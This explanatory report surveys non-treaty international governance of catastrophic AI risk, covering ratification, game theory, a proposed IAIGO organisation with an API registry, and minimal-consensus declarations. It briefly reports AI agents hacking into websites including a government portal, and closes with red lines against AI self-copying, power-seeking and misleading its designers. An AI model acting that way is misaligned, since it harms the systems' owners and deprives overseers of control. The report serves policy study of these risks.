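# Governing Catastrophic AI Risk Internationally Without a Treaty

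## What non-treaty governance means and why it is proposed for AI

Non-treaty governance of artificial intelligence is the attempt to reduce the dangers of advanced AI across borders without a treaty, which is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. Governments, companies and other organisations instead use published promises, technical standards, commercial contracts, groups of states with no founding charter, and control over who may use powerful models and the chips that run them. None of these tools is new. Banking supervisors have coordinated their rules without a treaty since the 1970s, and the internet's domain name system is managed largely through contracts.

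The case for non-treaty governance of AI rests mostly on necessity. AI systems can do harm far from the country that built them, the United States and China disagree about whether international rules should exist, and even governments that agree usually need years to bring a treaty into force. People who still want a binding treaty respond that governments will break non-binding promises when the stakes are highest.

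### Frontier models and the risks they carry

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. International proposals are driven by concern about catastrophic risk, which is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or civilisational damage. Such harm could come from misuse, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon or to attack a power grid. It could also come from loss of control, when an AI system does something its developers never intended and cannot stop.

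Small losses of control have already happened. Hürriyet Daily News, in *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), reported that agents (programs that carry out tasks online on their own) from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had hacked into websites including an Australian government portal, and that other developers then reported similar incidents. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but the developer and one of its victims were on different continents, which is the basic reason to doubt that one country's rules will be enough.

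The way a developer releases a model determines how much control anyone has over its use later. Many developers keep the model on computers they control and let customers use it through an API (application programming interface), which carries requests to the model and returns its answers. The developer can then watch for abuse, refuse a customer or switch the service off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work, and run it on their own machines. Nobody can recall those copies, so a promise the developer makes afterwards has no effect on them.

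### Treaties and ratification

*The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) takes its definition of a treaty from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out the rules for treaties. A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. Treaty status matters because it gives the parties a legal duty to keep the terms. A state that breaks them bears responsibility, and the injured party may claim reparations or take countermeasures.

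Signing a treaty is usually not enough to bind a state. The state must also ratify it, which is the formal act of consenting to be bound, and many countries require a vote in the legislature first. The American procedure matters most for AI because American companies build most frontier models. The president submits the treaty to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee may propose amendments. The full Senate then debates the text and may amend it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that senators finally vote on a resolution of ratification, rather than on the treaty itself. The resolution empowers the president to ratify the treaty and needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block it if all 100 attend. The Senate can also approve a treaty with conditions, which may require new negotiations with the other countries.

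Presidents now send few treaties to the Senate. Bradley and colleagues count about 23 a year under Bill Clinton, about 12 under George W. Bush, about five under Barack Obama, and five in total during Donald Trump's first three and a half years. When members of Congress asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the Iran nuclear deal was not a treaty, he replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore." He was exaggerating, since the Senate has approved treaties since then, including the one that let Finland and Sweden into NATO. But a treaty that a powerful American industry opposed would be much harder to pass.

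### What lies short of a treaty

American law also has a large category of executive agreements, which bind the United States under international law without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Other countries may therefore treat them as treaties. Congress can authorise or approve an executive agreement by ordinary legislation, or an earlier treaty can provide for it. A president can also make one alone, though most scholars confine that power to matters such as recognising foreign governments and settling claims. On that view, a president could not bind the country to limits on AI training without further authority. Congress could authorise or approve such an agreement without a Senate supermajority, though people who say that a treaty is impossible sometimes forget this option.

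A political commitment is a published promise by governments or companies that has no legal force. Both have signed the Paris Call on security in cyberspace, for example. Between governments, the choice of a single verb can determine whether a promise is a political commitment or a treaty obligation. The drafters of the Paris Agreement on climate change wrote that states "should" meet their emissions targets, rather than "shall", and this let the Obama administration join without asking the Senate. An official at the US Federal Trade Commission told Bradley and colleagues that State Department lawyers clear many such documents by email, sometimes asking only that "shall" be changed to "intend to".

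In practice, binding and nonbinding agreements can be hard to tell apart. Bradley and colleagues collected more than eight hundred joint statements from the White House and the State Department, and 84% of them contain the word "will", which the State Department advises against using in nonbinding texts. The United States regarded the 2015 Iran deal as nonbinding, while Iran insisted that it was binding.

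States can also cooperate through bodies that have no founding treaty. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposed models, contrasts formal organisations such as the World Trade Organization with informal ones such as the G7, the G20 and BRICS, where governments meet and issue statements. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues that suitability to the problem only partly explains why states choose informal bodies. Governments may also choose them because domestic opponents would block a formal body or because their negotiators want more discretion, and when states disagree about the form, the more powerful ones tend to get the one they prefer. The informality of an AI body would therefore not by itself be a sign of good design.

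Private organisations can set standards and make contracts without governments. A standards organisation publishes a technical rule, such as the ISO 14001 standard for environmental management, and firms adopt it because customers, insurers or regulators look for it. Non-treaty governance can also be legally binding, as contracts are, because domestic law governs them and domestic courts enforce them. A cloud company that writes safety conditions into its terms of service can cut off a customer in another country who breaks them, and no legislature has to ratify anything.

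How much an agreement constrains its parties depends on whether it is legally binding, how precise its rules are, and whether the parties let an outside body interpret and apply them. A vague treaty with no one to interpret it can be weaker in practice than a precise political commitment with inspectors.

### Why governments choose promises, and what they give up

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that informal agreements are attractive because they are quick and quiet, avoid the political obstacles of ratification, and let the parties modify or drop them later. Lipson adds that they can also settle serious matters, as when the United States and the Soviet Union resolved the Cuban missile crisis by informal agreement.

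A better parallel for AI is SALT II, the US-Soviet agreement to limit nuclear missiles, which the United States signed in 1979 but never ratified. Although Ronald Reagan disliked it, the State Department announced in March 1981 that the United States would not undercut the agreement as long as the Soviets did not either, and Reagan confirmed this in May 1982. By 1984 he was sending Congress a list of Soviet violations, and the Soviets were making accusations of their own. In June 1985 Reagan repeated the promise, but called a new Soviet missile an irreversible breach and reserved the right to respond. So two hostile powers kept to much of an unratified agreement for years because each wanted the other to keep to it. They also spent much of that time arguing about cheating, and no one had the authority to settle those disputes.

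Governments give up credibility when they use nonbinding agreements, which are easier to leave and which no court will enforce. An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Bradley and colleagues in an interview that the official's office generally prefers binding agreements for sharing information because these give the commitment more weight. When George W. Bush offered Vladimir Putin a nonbinding deal on reducing weapons, Putin insisted on a legally binding one, partly to secure the American commitment.

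### Coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas

Whether a promise without legal force can work depends largely on what the parties would gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two situations that people often group together as "cooperation."

Take two AI developers, A and B, who want to learn from each other's accidents and have to pick a format for reporting them. The first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's. The numbers are only illustrative.

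| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses format 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A uses format 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a coordination problem. If either A or B expects the other to use format 1, it does best by using format 1 too. Neither gains by breaking the rule, so neither needs to threaten the other. They only need to know which format the other will use, and a press release is enough for that. Bradley and colleagues quote the philosopher Andrei Marmor, who holds that for recurring problems of this sort "it makes no practical difference" whether the agreement is binding. In practice, A may have already built its software around format 1 and B around format 2, in which case they will haggle. But both will have a reason to stick to whichever format they choose.

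A and B can now either release a new model immediately or hold it back for three months of safety tests.

| | B tests first | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A tests first | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases at once | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by releasing at once and 3 by testing. If B releases at once, A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by testing. A therefore releases at once whatever B does, and so does B, for the same reason. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both end up with 2 when each would have had 3 if both had tested. Announcing a promise to test doesn't change this by itself, because each developer does best when it breaks its promise and the other keeps its own.

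Cheating has to carry a penalty. In this table, any penalty above 1 is enough. With a penalty of 1.5, a developer who releases early while the other tests gets 2.5, which is worse than the 3 it would get by testing. A treaty can supply part of that penalty but rarely all of it, because there is no world police force to enforce it. Bradley and colleagues note that compliance with both binding and nonbinding agreements often rests on self-interest, reciprocity, reputation and informal sanctions. Binding agreements tend to be harder to abandon, which is useful in a prisoner's dilemma.

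Repetition can also give developers a reason to keep their promises. Suppose A and B face this choice with every new model, and each permanently stops testing once the other has cheated. Cheating then yields 4 once and 2 in every later round, while keeping the promise yields 3 every round. If a developer values each round at a fraction *d* of the round before, keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), or *d* ≥ ½. That threshold is not demanding, and similar logic sustained SALT II. But the calculation assumes that each side can see what the other did and that later rounds matter. A government that believes the first country to reach some level of AI will stay ahead forever has little reason to care about later rounds.

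International AI policy contains both kinds of problem. Common formats for incident reports, shared testing methods and an agreed emergency phone number are mostly coordination problems. Delaying a profitable model or forgoing a military advantage looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma. Preventing misuse falls in between. Every government wants to keep models that help with bioweapons away from terrorists, but each developer would rather its competitors bore the cost of the safeguards.

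### Why a treaty looks out of reach for now

The American government explicitly opposes global governance of AI. In June 2026 Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg rejected a global framework for AI and urged "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies, as IANS reported in *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but conceded that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Trump takes this stance because he fears that international governance would hold the United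 States back in its race with China, which is how a player in the second table reasons.

Trump objects to international regulation in general, not only to treaties. Even a political commitment, which doesn't require the Senate's consent, would still need White House support. But the administration does use declarations with chosen partners when it likes the content. Helberg made his remarks while unveiling a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit the administration had convened.

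China's government takes nearly the opposite line in public. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (Irish Times, 2026) described it as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. In October it published a "Xiong'an Vision" for AI rules centred on the UN. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) connects this with a bid for support among developing countries, many of which were left out of earlier AI initiatives. At the Shenzhen talks, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). None of this commits China to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres, and China risks little by favouring a treaty that the other side is certain to refuse.

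Countries have divided even over a modest UN resolution on AI, and a treaty with real limits would be far harder to agree on. On 25 November 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft would do little more than affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI in development, and support a scientific panel and a dialogue. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all objected. The vote is limited evidence of disagreement over substance, because Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

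Treaties can also take years to enter into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties opened for signature in May 1969 but entered into force only in January 1980, once thirty-five states had ratified it. Frontier AI models go out of date in months. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, adds that delay does harm beyond the lost time, because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on a marginal issue. When AI became a matter of economic strategy, political leaders reopened compromises that officials had already reached, and the act almost failed.

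Leicht's argument applies to non-treaty governance as well as treaties, because it covers any institution or conditional commitment that countries set up before dangerous systems arrive. Leicht thinks that advocates treat AI governance as a design problem, when the great powers lack the incentive to accept any design. Verification would also require them to expose secrets about their best models. On this view, governments will act only after a shock, and then narrowly, much as the naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 once Britain could no longer afford the arms race. This may well be right about the great powers, but it is less clearly right about companies, cloud providers and standards bodies, which can act without waiting for a summit. Even Leicht wants workable proposals prepared in advance.

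Without a treaty, several jobs have to be done by other means. The parties must first agree on what they want to prevent, then set up a body or procedure to decide the rules and update them. Companies and governments have to commit publicly to those rules. Someone has to control access to models and computing power, so that the rules also reach people who made no commitment, and someone has to check what developers do. The arrangement must also get those who would gain by breaking the rules to comply.

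## One complete design: the proposed International AI Governance Organisation

Judit Bayer, who teaches media law and international law at Budapest Business School, has proposed a single organisation to do all of these jobs. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, called it the Global AI Treaty Organisation (GAITO). Bayer (2026), in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, renamed it the International AI Governance Organisation (IAIGO) and developed the design further. The two versions share most of their parts but differ on whether the organisation needs a treaty.

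Bayer's organisation, which would not halt development at all, shares its acronym with an older proposal. Christoph (2024), in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, proposed a treaty body under the United Nations to enforce a global moratorium on the unauthorised development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. That body would need five to seven years to become fully operational.

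### A mandate limited to catastrophe

Bayer starts with why governments disagree. She places states on two scales, one running from liberal to illiberal government, the other from putting the interests of companies and elites first to putting the well-being of society first. Western Europe and the United States are close together on the first scale and further apart on the second. An agreement that takes a position on either scale will therefore alienate some of the governments it needs.

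Bayer's solution is to start at what she calls "level zero", with a goal so basic that every state and major company could accept it. IAIGO would try only to prevent catastrophe, whether from an AI system that escapes human control or from someone who misuses a frontier model. It would not cover privacy, bias or market regulation. The founding agreement would not mention human rights or constitutional values, because she thinks international bodies cooperate better when they don't discuss values. The organisation could take up these issues later through optional protocols and new branches, as the UN did.

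Bayer compares the threat to an alien invasion, which might lead governments to set aside their feuds. She adds that compromise seems easier while the danger is remote, since a state gives up little by promising to cooperate against something it considers unlikely. But that promise may become hard to keep once the danger is close.

Bayer concedes that even this goal rests on a value judgment, that human life and civilisation are worth preserving. It can conflict with profit, because a company might accept a small chance of human extinction in return for a likely gain. Enforcement could also reintroduce other values, because she wants to build on the terms of service of developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which she describes as prohibiting military, surveillance and disinformation uses. Governments disagree about surveillance and military AI at least as sharply as they do about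 privacy. So IAIGO could borrow the developers' method of writing rules into contracts, but it would have to drop much of what those contracts prohibit.

### Members, charter and crisis bodies

IAIGO would be a multistakeholder body, meaning that governments, companies, researchers and civil society would all take part in decisions. Bayer wants to include governments for their credibility and enforcement power, companies because they own the infrastructure, researchers for their knowledge of frontier systems, and civil society to hold the others to account.

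Giving companies a formal seat is the most contentious of these choices. Bayer defends it by likening large technology companies to medieval lords, who held land and vassals and supplied their kings with soldiers. States already find such companies hard to regulate, and the companies already lobby, so she would rather they lobbied within an open procedure. She also sees a diplomatic advantage, since the United States regards its technology companies as strategic assets. Giving them seats would recognise the country's weight in AI while keeping all states equal in the organisation.

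The founding charter would contain only a short set of "IAIGO Principles" on transparency, non-malicious deployment and minimum standards for reducing the risks of AGI. Every participant would have to accept them. Technical working groups would turn the Principles into detailed standards and revise these as the technology changed. In the earlier version, Bayer also asks for a system to signal and oversee AGI development. Neither version gives a threshold for which models are dangerous enough to fall under the rules, so the working groups would also have to set one.

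Regions and industries could go beyond the global standards through what Bayer calls second-layer agreements. The EU or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), for example, could adopt stricter rules as long as their systems stayed compatible with the global standards on traceability and accountability. Bayer also expects some states to want to use control over APIs for purposes other than safety, and suggests that regional agreements could prohibit this.

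For emergencies, IAIGO would have a Rapid-Response Operative Body and a Scientific Crisis Board. Bayer wants both to be able to meet within hours when a system shows signs of misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or when someone deploys a model dangerously. National authorities and scientific advisers would send them information in real time. She does not say what either body could order. Meeting quickly is of limited use unless somebody then acts just as quickly, and the people who can switch off a model work for the developer or its cloud company.

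Bayer worries about capture, meaning control of a governing body by those it governs or by one powerful member. Companies would help regulate APIs but could not define the risk categories alone. IAIGO would publish its decisions, audit results and enforcement actions, rotate its seats, and give members a right of appeal.

### Four organisations as models

Bayer chose this structure by comparing four existing organisations: the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's system of names; the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes technical standards; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear activities; and the World Trade Organization (WTO). She rates all four as highly influential in their fields.

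| Organisation | Task | Who takes part | How it enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN | Managing internet identifiers | Multistakeholder | Contracts |
| IEEE | Technical standards | Engineers and researchers | Adoption is voluntary |
| IAEA | Nuclear safety | States | Monitoring, then escalation to the UN |
| WTO | Trade rules | States | Binding legal system |

Bayer concludes that legitimacy, flexibility and enforceability tend to trade off against one another. Bodies that adapt quickly usually cannot compel anyone, and those with enforcement powers often become politicised and slow. She therefore wants a hybrid that combines the legitimacy states provide with the speed of engineers and companies. She also finds the IEEE encouraging because its members agree on standards even when their governments are hostile to each other. She thinks the IAEA is only a partial model because AI develops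 faster than nuclear technology and in many more places.

Bayer argues that international bodies are effective only when they control a bottleneck, something that others need and cannot easily get elsewhere, and she relies on this lesson more than any other. The International Monetary Fund controls loans, for example, and ICANN controls the top of the internet's naming system. She calls ICANN the only multistakeholder body with hard power in practice, and its power rests on private contracts.

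The four models therefore support IAIGO less than their number might suggest. The IAEA and the WTO both rest on treaties, and the IEEE has no power to enforce its standards. Only ICANN can enforce its rules without a treaty, so the case for IAIGO depends heavily on whether AI has a similar bottleneck.

### The European Union as founder

Bayer wants the European Union to bring the parties together. Its rules on data protection and digital markets have influenced companies well beyond its borders, a pattern scholars call the Brussels Effect. She thinks the United States has lost trust in international forums and China's approach to governance meets ideological resistance, whereas the EU is neutral enough for rivals to trust. To play this role, the EU would have to keep its own values out of the charter, including the commitment to privacy it is best known for.

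Bayer acknowledged in 2025 that the EU's AI Act was losing support even among EU officials and that people disputed how strong the Brussels Effect still was. The EU's neutrality is also questionable, since it joined the United States in objecting to Russia's AI resolution at the UN. That makes the EU a plausible host for talks with Washington, but Beijing might see it as aligned with the United States.

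### The registry of APIs

Bayer chooses APIs as the bottleneck because AI models affect the world largely through their connections to networks and other software. She rejects data and algorithms because people can create, steal or copy them, and cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Controls on chips or training might have some effect, but she fears they would drive development underground, as Prohibition did with alcohol in the United States.

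Nothing makes APIs scarce, as she acknowledges, since anyone can create another one. She would make them scarce by legal means. Customers of an AI developer usually identify themselves with an access key, a secret string of characters that their software sends with each request. Using such keys, the lever would work like this:

1. IAIGO sets up a central registry of the APIs through which people use high-risk models.
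2. Each provider signs a contract with IAIGO. The provider accepts the basic standards and promises to enforce them against its own customers.
3. Audits or licensing conditions test whether providers comply, and cloud companies may write the same standards into their service agreements.
4. A provider or customer that breaks the rules can lose its registration or its access keys, and IAIGO can name it on a public list.

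Cancelling an access key mainly penalises customers, whom developers can already cut off. IAIGO could not cut off a developer by cancelling keys that the developer issues, unless every key had to pass through a system that IAIGO ran. Bayer leaves open whether keys would have to do so.

Losing its registration hurts a developer only if others then refuse to deal with it. Cloud companies could refuse to host unregistered APIs, and large customers could refuse to buy access to them. The provision on cloud agreements may therefore be the most important part of the lever, though Bayer gives it only a few words.

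Bayer lists several ways around the registry. Developers could use unregistered APIs, clone a registered one, or run a model in a closed loop with no outside access. A group of connected but specialised AI systems could do as much harm as an AGI, and a superintelligent system with no API could still act by influencing people. Even so, she expects the registry to make malicious attacks considerably harder, because people usually reach publicly available models through public APIs.

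Bayer's objection to chip controls partly applies to the registry too, because developers who dislike its conditions can also go underground. She intends the conditions to secure transparency and safety, not to restrict access, so fewer developers should have a reason to evade them. The registry has a more basic limit, which is that it covers only models that outsiders can use. A developer could lose control of a model during internal testing without breaking any rule about APIs. Bayer also wants oversight of AGI development, which would need another source of information.

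### The .aiapi domain

Bayer would also ask ICANN to create a new top-level domain, .aiapi, for registered APIs. A top-level domain is the last part of an internet name, such as .com or .org. A certified developer might offer its model at an address like model.example.aiapi, and the ending would show customers and automated tools that IAIGO had approved the model.

When a program contacts a .aiapi address, the domain name system looks up the name and returns the number of a server. If IAIGO withdrew the name, the look-up would fail, and software that relied on it would stop working until someone entered a new address. But IAIGO would control only the name, so the server would keep running. The developer could give it another name, such as api.example.com, or tell customers to connect to the number directly.

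The label could still be valuable. If a bank set its systems to connect only to addresses ending in .aiapi, a developer that lost its .aiapi name would lose the bank as a customer. But Bayer expects the domain to work largely through visibility and reputation, and accepts that it would not cover private systems.

ICANN could not police the domain for IAIGO. The opening article of its bylaws, *Mission, Commitments and Core Values*, bars it from regulating the services that use internet names, or the content they carry, beyond its task of keeping the naming system stable and secure. It can, however, enforce contracts that serve this task. ICANN's *New gTLD Program Applicant Guidebook* lets an applicant for a new domain offer extra commitments, which become binding if ICANN approves them. ICANN does not enforce separate agreements between the applicant and anyone else, and it refuses commitments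 that conflict with its bylaws. It might well refuse a commitment to expel developers who skip a safety test, in which case IAIGO would have to run .aiapi itself or make its own contract with the company that did.

ICANN already has a rule close to what Bayer wants. People who register a name in a domain linked to a highly regulated industry, such as .bet or .care, must declare that they hold any licences they need. But ICANN applies this rule to industries where governments already require a licence or accreditation. For .aiapi to qualify, governments would first have to license AI providers, so IAIGO would be relying on state regulation after all.

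IAIGO does not exist, so it also missed ICANN's latest round of applications for new domains. The round ran from 30 April to 12 August 2026, with a base fee of $227,000 per application, according to CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026). The previous round was in 2012, and *FAQs for the upcoming ICANN 2026 application round* (2026), a guide from the French domain registry Afnic, gave no date for the next because ICANN had not announced one. Businesses have applied for names similar to .aiapi. CaptainDNS reports that the October list included ten applications for .api, and CircleID's *From Apps to Agents* names Google, OpenAI and Meta among the applicants for .agent. ICANN has not yet put any of the new domains into service, but developers who don't want to meet the conditions of .aiapi may eventually be able to use .api instead.

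### An invented case: the unregistered API

Suppose a developer called Ostrel has trained a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in power station software. Ostrel sells API access to the model through its own website and has never signed a contract with IAIGO. The company and the figures below are invented.

IAIGO might not notice, because its registry would list only the APIs that owners had chosen to register. A competitor would be more likely to complain, especially one that had paid for safeguards and was losing customers to Ostrel. The competitor could easily show that the API was unregistered, but it would be harder to show that the model was high-risk. Someone would have to buy access and test it, and Ostrel could insist that it was selling an ordinary coding assistant.

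Under the 2026 design, the Scientific Crisis Board could assess the danger and the Rapid-Response Operative Body could meet the same day. States could not veto technical enforcement. Bayer does not specify which of the two bodies would make the final decision or how much evidence it would need. Under the 2025 design, member states could keep control of enforcement, so the organisation would probably refer the matter to Ostrel's home government. If that government had not joined, or regarded Ostrel as a national champion, the complaint might go no further.

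Ostrel has no registration or .aiapi name to lose. IAIGO could put the company on its public list, but any further consequences would depend on how others reacted. If joining IAIGO cost Ostrel $10 million a year in testing and delay, it would pay off only when the customers who insist on registration brought in more than $10 million a year in profit.

Its choice of servers matters even more. If Ostrel rents them from a cloud company that has agreed to host only registered APIs, the company can shut the service down, and Ostrel earns nothing until it finds another host. If Ostrel owns its servers and sells to customers who don't care about registration, IAIGO cannot stop it. Only a government could, by sending in the police or obtaining a court order.

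A registered developer that did the same thing would be worse off than Ostrel, because it would appear on the list and also lose its registration and its name. Joining therefore has to bring developers enough business to make up for the penalties it exposes them to.

### With or without a treaty

Between the two versions, Bayer reduced the role of states without removing it.

| | GAITO (2025) | IAIGO (2026) |
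|---|---|---|
| Founding agreement | A treaty | A short charter, with no universal treaty |
| Government veto | Over basic ethical standards | Over foundational standards, but not technical enforcement |
| Enforcement | Could remain with member states | Loss of registration or keys, or a place on a public list |

In her 2026 paper, Bayer concludes that IAIGO "sidesteps the need for state coercion or treaty ratification", but she also describes the inclusion of states as crucial for enforcement. She may have changed her mind since her 2025 article, so it would be unfair to hold that article's use of the word "treaty" against the later design, although the later design raises similar questions without the word.

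The founders could avoid ratification by setting up IAIGO as a private association, offering governments seats, and publishing the Principles as a political commitment, but governments would then have no legal duty to support the organisation. If the charter instead bound states under international law, many governments would need to ratify it. Bayer calls the Principles the "legal and normative backbone" of IAIGO, which is compatible with either arrangement.

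She does not say whether each government would hold a veto or only governments as a group. If each held one, the United States could join and then block the basic standards, and Trump's rejection of global AI regulation suggests it might. If governments voted as a group, they would need a rule for counting votes. Either way, the organisation would need the consent of at least some governments to adopt its basic standards, even without asking them to ratify a treaty.

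The claim about coercion is stronger, because IAIGO could remove a developer from its registry without help from any government. Courts would still settle any dispute over the contract, but few people would call that state coercion. The claim is weakest for developers like Ostrel that never sign. To stop them, IAIGO would need cloud companies and customers to refuse to deal with them, or a government to act.

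So a more modest version of Bayer's claim is defensible. Without a ratified treaty, IAIGO could run a registry and penalise the developers who had joined it. It would still need governments to approve its basic standards, and either governments or cloud companies to deal with developers who had not joined.

### What the design assumes

For IAIGO to prevent catastrophes in the way Bayer intends, four things have to be true:

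1. Rival governments and companies will agree on a minimum if the agreement leaves out the other matters that divide them.
2. A body made up of governments, companies, researchers and civil society can take decisions without its most powerful members capturing it.
3. Control over access to APIs gives real control over who can use dangerous models.
4. Exclusion costs a developer or customer more than it would gain by ignoring the rules.

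## Agreeing on a minimum: narrow mandates and shared red lines

Bayer's plan depends on a minimal consensus, an agreement deliberately limited to the few points that parties with different values can all accept. Governments, scientists and campaigners have written several such texts for AI since 2023, so there is some evidence about who signs them and what they change.

### Why a shorter text can have more members

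Suppose four governments are drafting an agreement on AI, and each has decided which clauses it could accept. Everything in the table is invented.

| Clause | A | B | C | D | Members if the text ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only humans decide to use nuclear weapons | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| 2. Developers stop models from helping to make bioweapons | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
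| 3. Members tell each other about serious incidents | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| 4. Developers test frontier models before release | yes | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| 5. Foreign inspectors check the tests | yes | no | no | yes | 1 |
| 6. Nobody uses AI for mass surveillance | no | no | yes | yes | 0 |

A government joins only if it can accept every clause, so adding a clause never increases membership and may reduce it. Membership can shrink even when each clause is popular, because different governments object to different clauses. Three governments accept clause 3 and three accept clause 4, but only A and C accept both. Once clause 6 is added, no government accepts the whole text, although at least two accept each clause.

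Real negotiations are less rigid because governments trade concessions. D might accept clause 3 in return for a seventh clause that gave it cheaper computing power, and the longer text would then have more members. The table also gives all members equal weight. If most frontier developers were in D, an agreement on incidents among A, B and C would miss most incidents. Clause 1 may also change nothing, if all four accept it only because none of them ever meant to let a machine launch its missiles.

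### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. People can agree to protect an endangered species, for example, even if some feel a duty to nature, some worry about the ecosystem and others hope to find new medicines. Sunstein was thinking mainly of judges, who have to decide cases together even when their philosophies differ.

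Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021, hoping to bridge a divide between people who worked on the present harms of AI and people who worried about much more powerful systems later. Both groups could support some of the same policies for their own reasons. Some of the logic carries over to rival states, though the comparison is a stretch because they may be preparing to fight each other. The United States and China can both say they want to keep terrorists from using AI to make a virus without approving of each other's political systems.

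Sunstein also pointed out that people can agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people still disagree about abortion. Similarly, governments that agree AI must stay under human control still have to work out most of what that requires. Most AI texts so far state principles this broad. With a narrower agreement, such as one that developers must stop their models from explaining how to make smallpox, everyone would know roughly what to do.

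The parties also need to agree on some facts, even if their reasons differ. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that international agreements cannot proceed without a shared basic assessment of the risks, and that governments are losing the means to establish one. Sunstein's approach is little help with a government that considers loss of control over AI unrealistic.

### What governments have signed

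The first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023, produced the Bletchley Declaration. The reference page *International AI Safety Summits* lists 28 countries and the EU as signatories. They included the United States and China, so the declaration is the strongest evidence that a narrow text can attract rivals. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* emphasises its explicit focus on advanced capabilities and extreme risks, at a time when the UN and others were already working on wider questions. The signatories promised to cooperate on understanding those risks but set no limit on any model. The most concrete result was a panel of experts to write an International AI Safety Report.

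A year later the United States and China agreed on something much more specific. Meeting in Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the Chinese government's summary made the same point.

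The understanding covers only two of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons, and it has no inspections. It is also narrower than people often assume, because the White House's wording mentions only the decision to use the weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes it as also including an agreement not to integrate AI into nuclear command and control systems. Under the White House's wording, an AI system could still read the satellite images, conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a launch, and a president with six minutes to accept or reject the recommendation would still count as being in control.

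The most ambitious appeal from sitting leaders is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September 2026. Finland and Norway led the effort. Leaders or ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, signed the published version, as did the president of the European Commission. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

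Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not sign. That leaves out the two countries that build most frontier models. The UK's absence may not reflect disagreement with the substance, since Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement himself.

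The signatories called for mandatory testing but made no commitments. None promised to pass a law requiring it at home, though several could do so without waiting for other countries. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, responded similarly to that week's speeches and declarations at the UN. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls but wanted every country to start licensing AI companies immediately and bar from its market any that could not meet basic safety requirements.

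### Red lines from scientists and campaigners

People who don't represent governments can afford to be more specific. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five red lines, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out. No AI system should:

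- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

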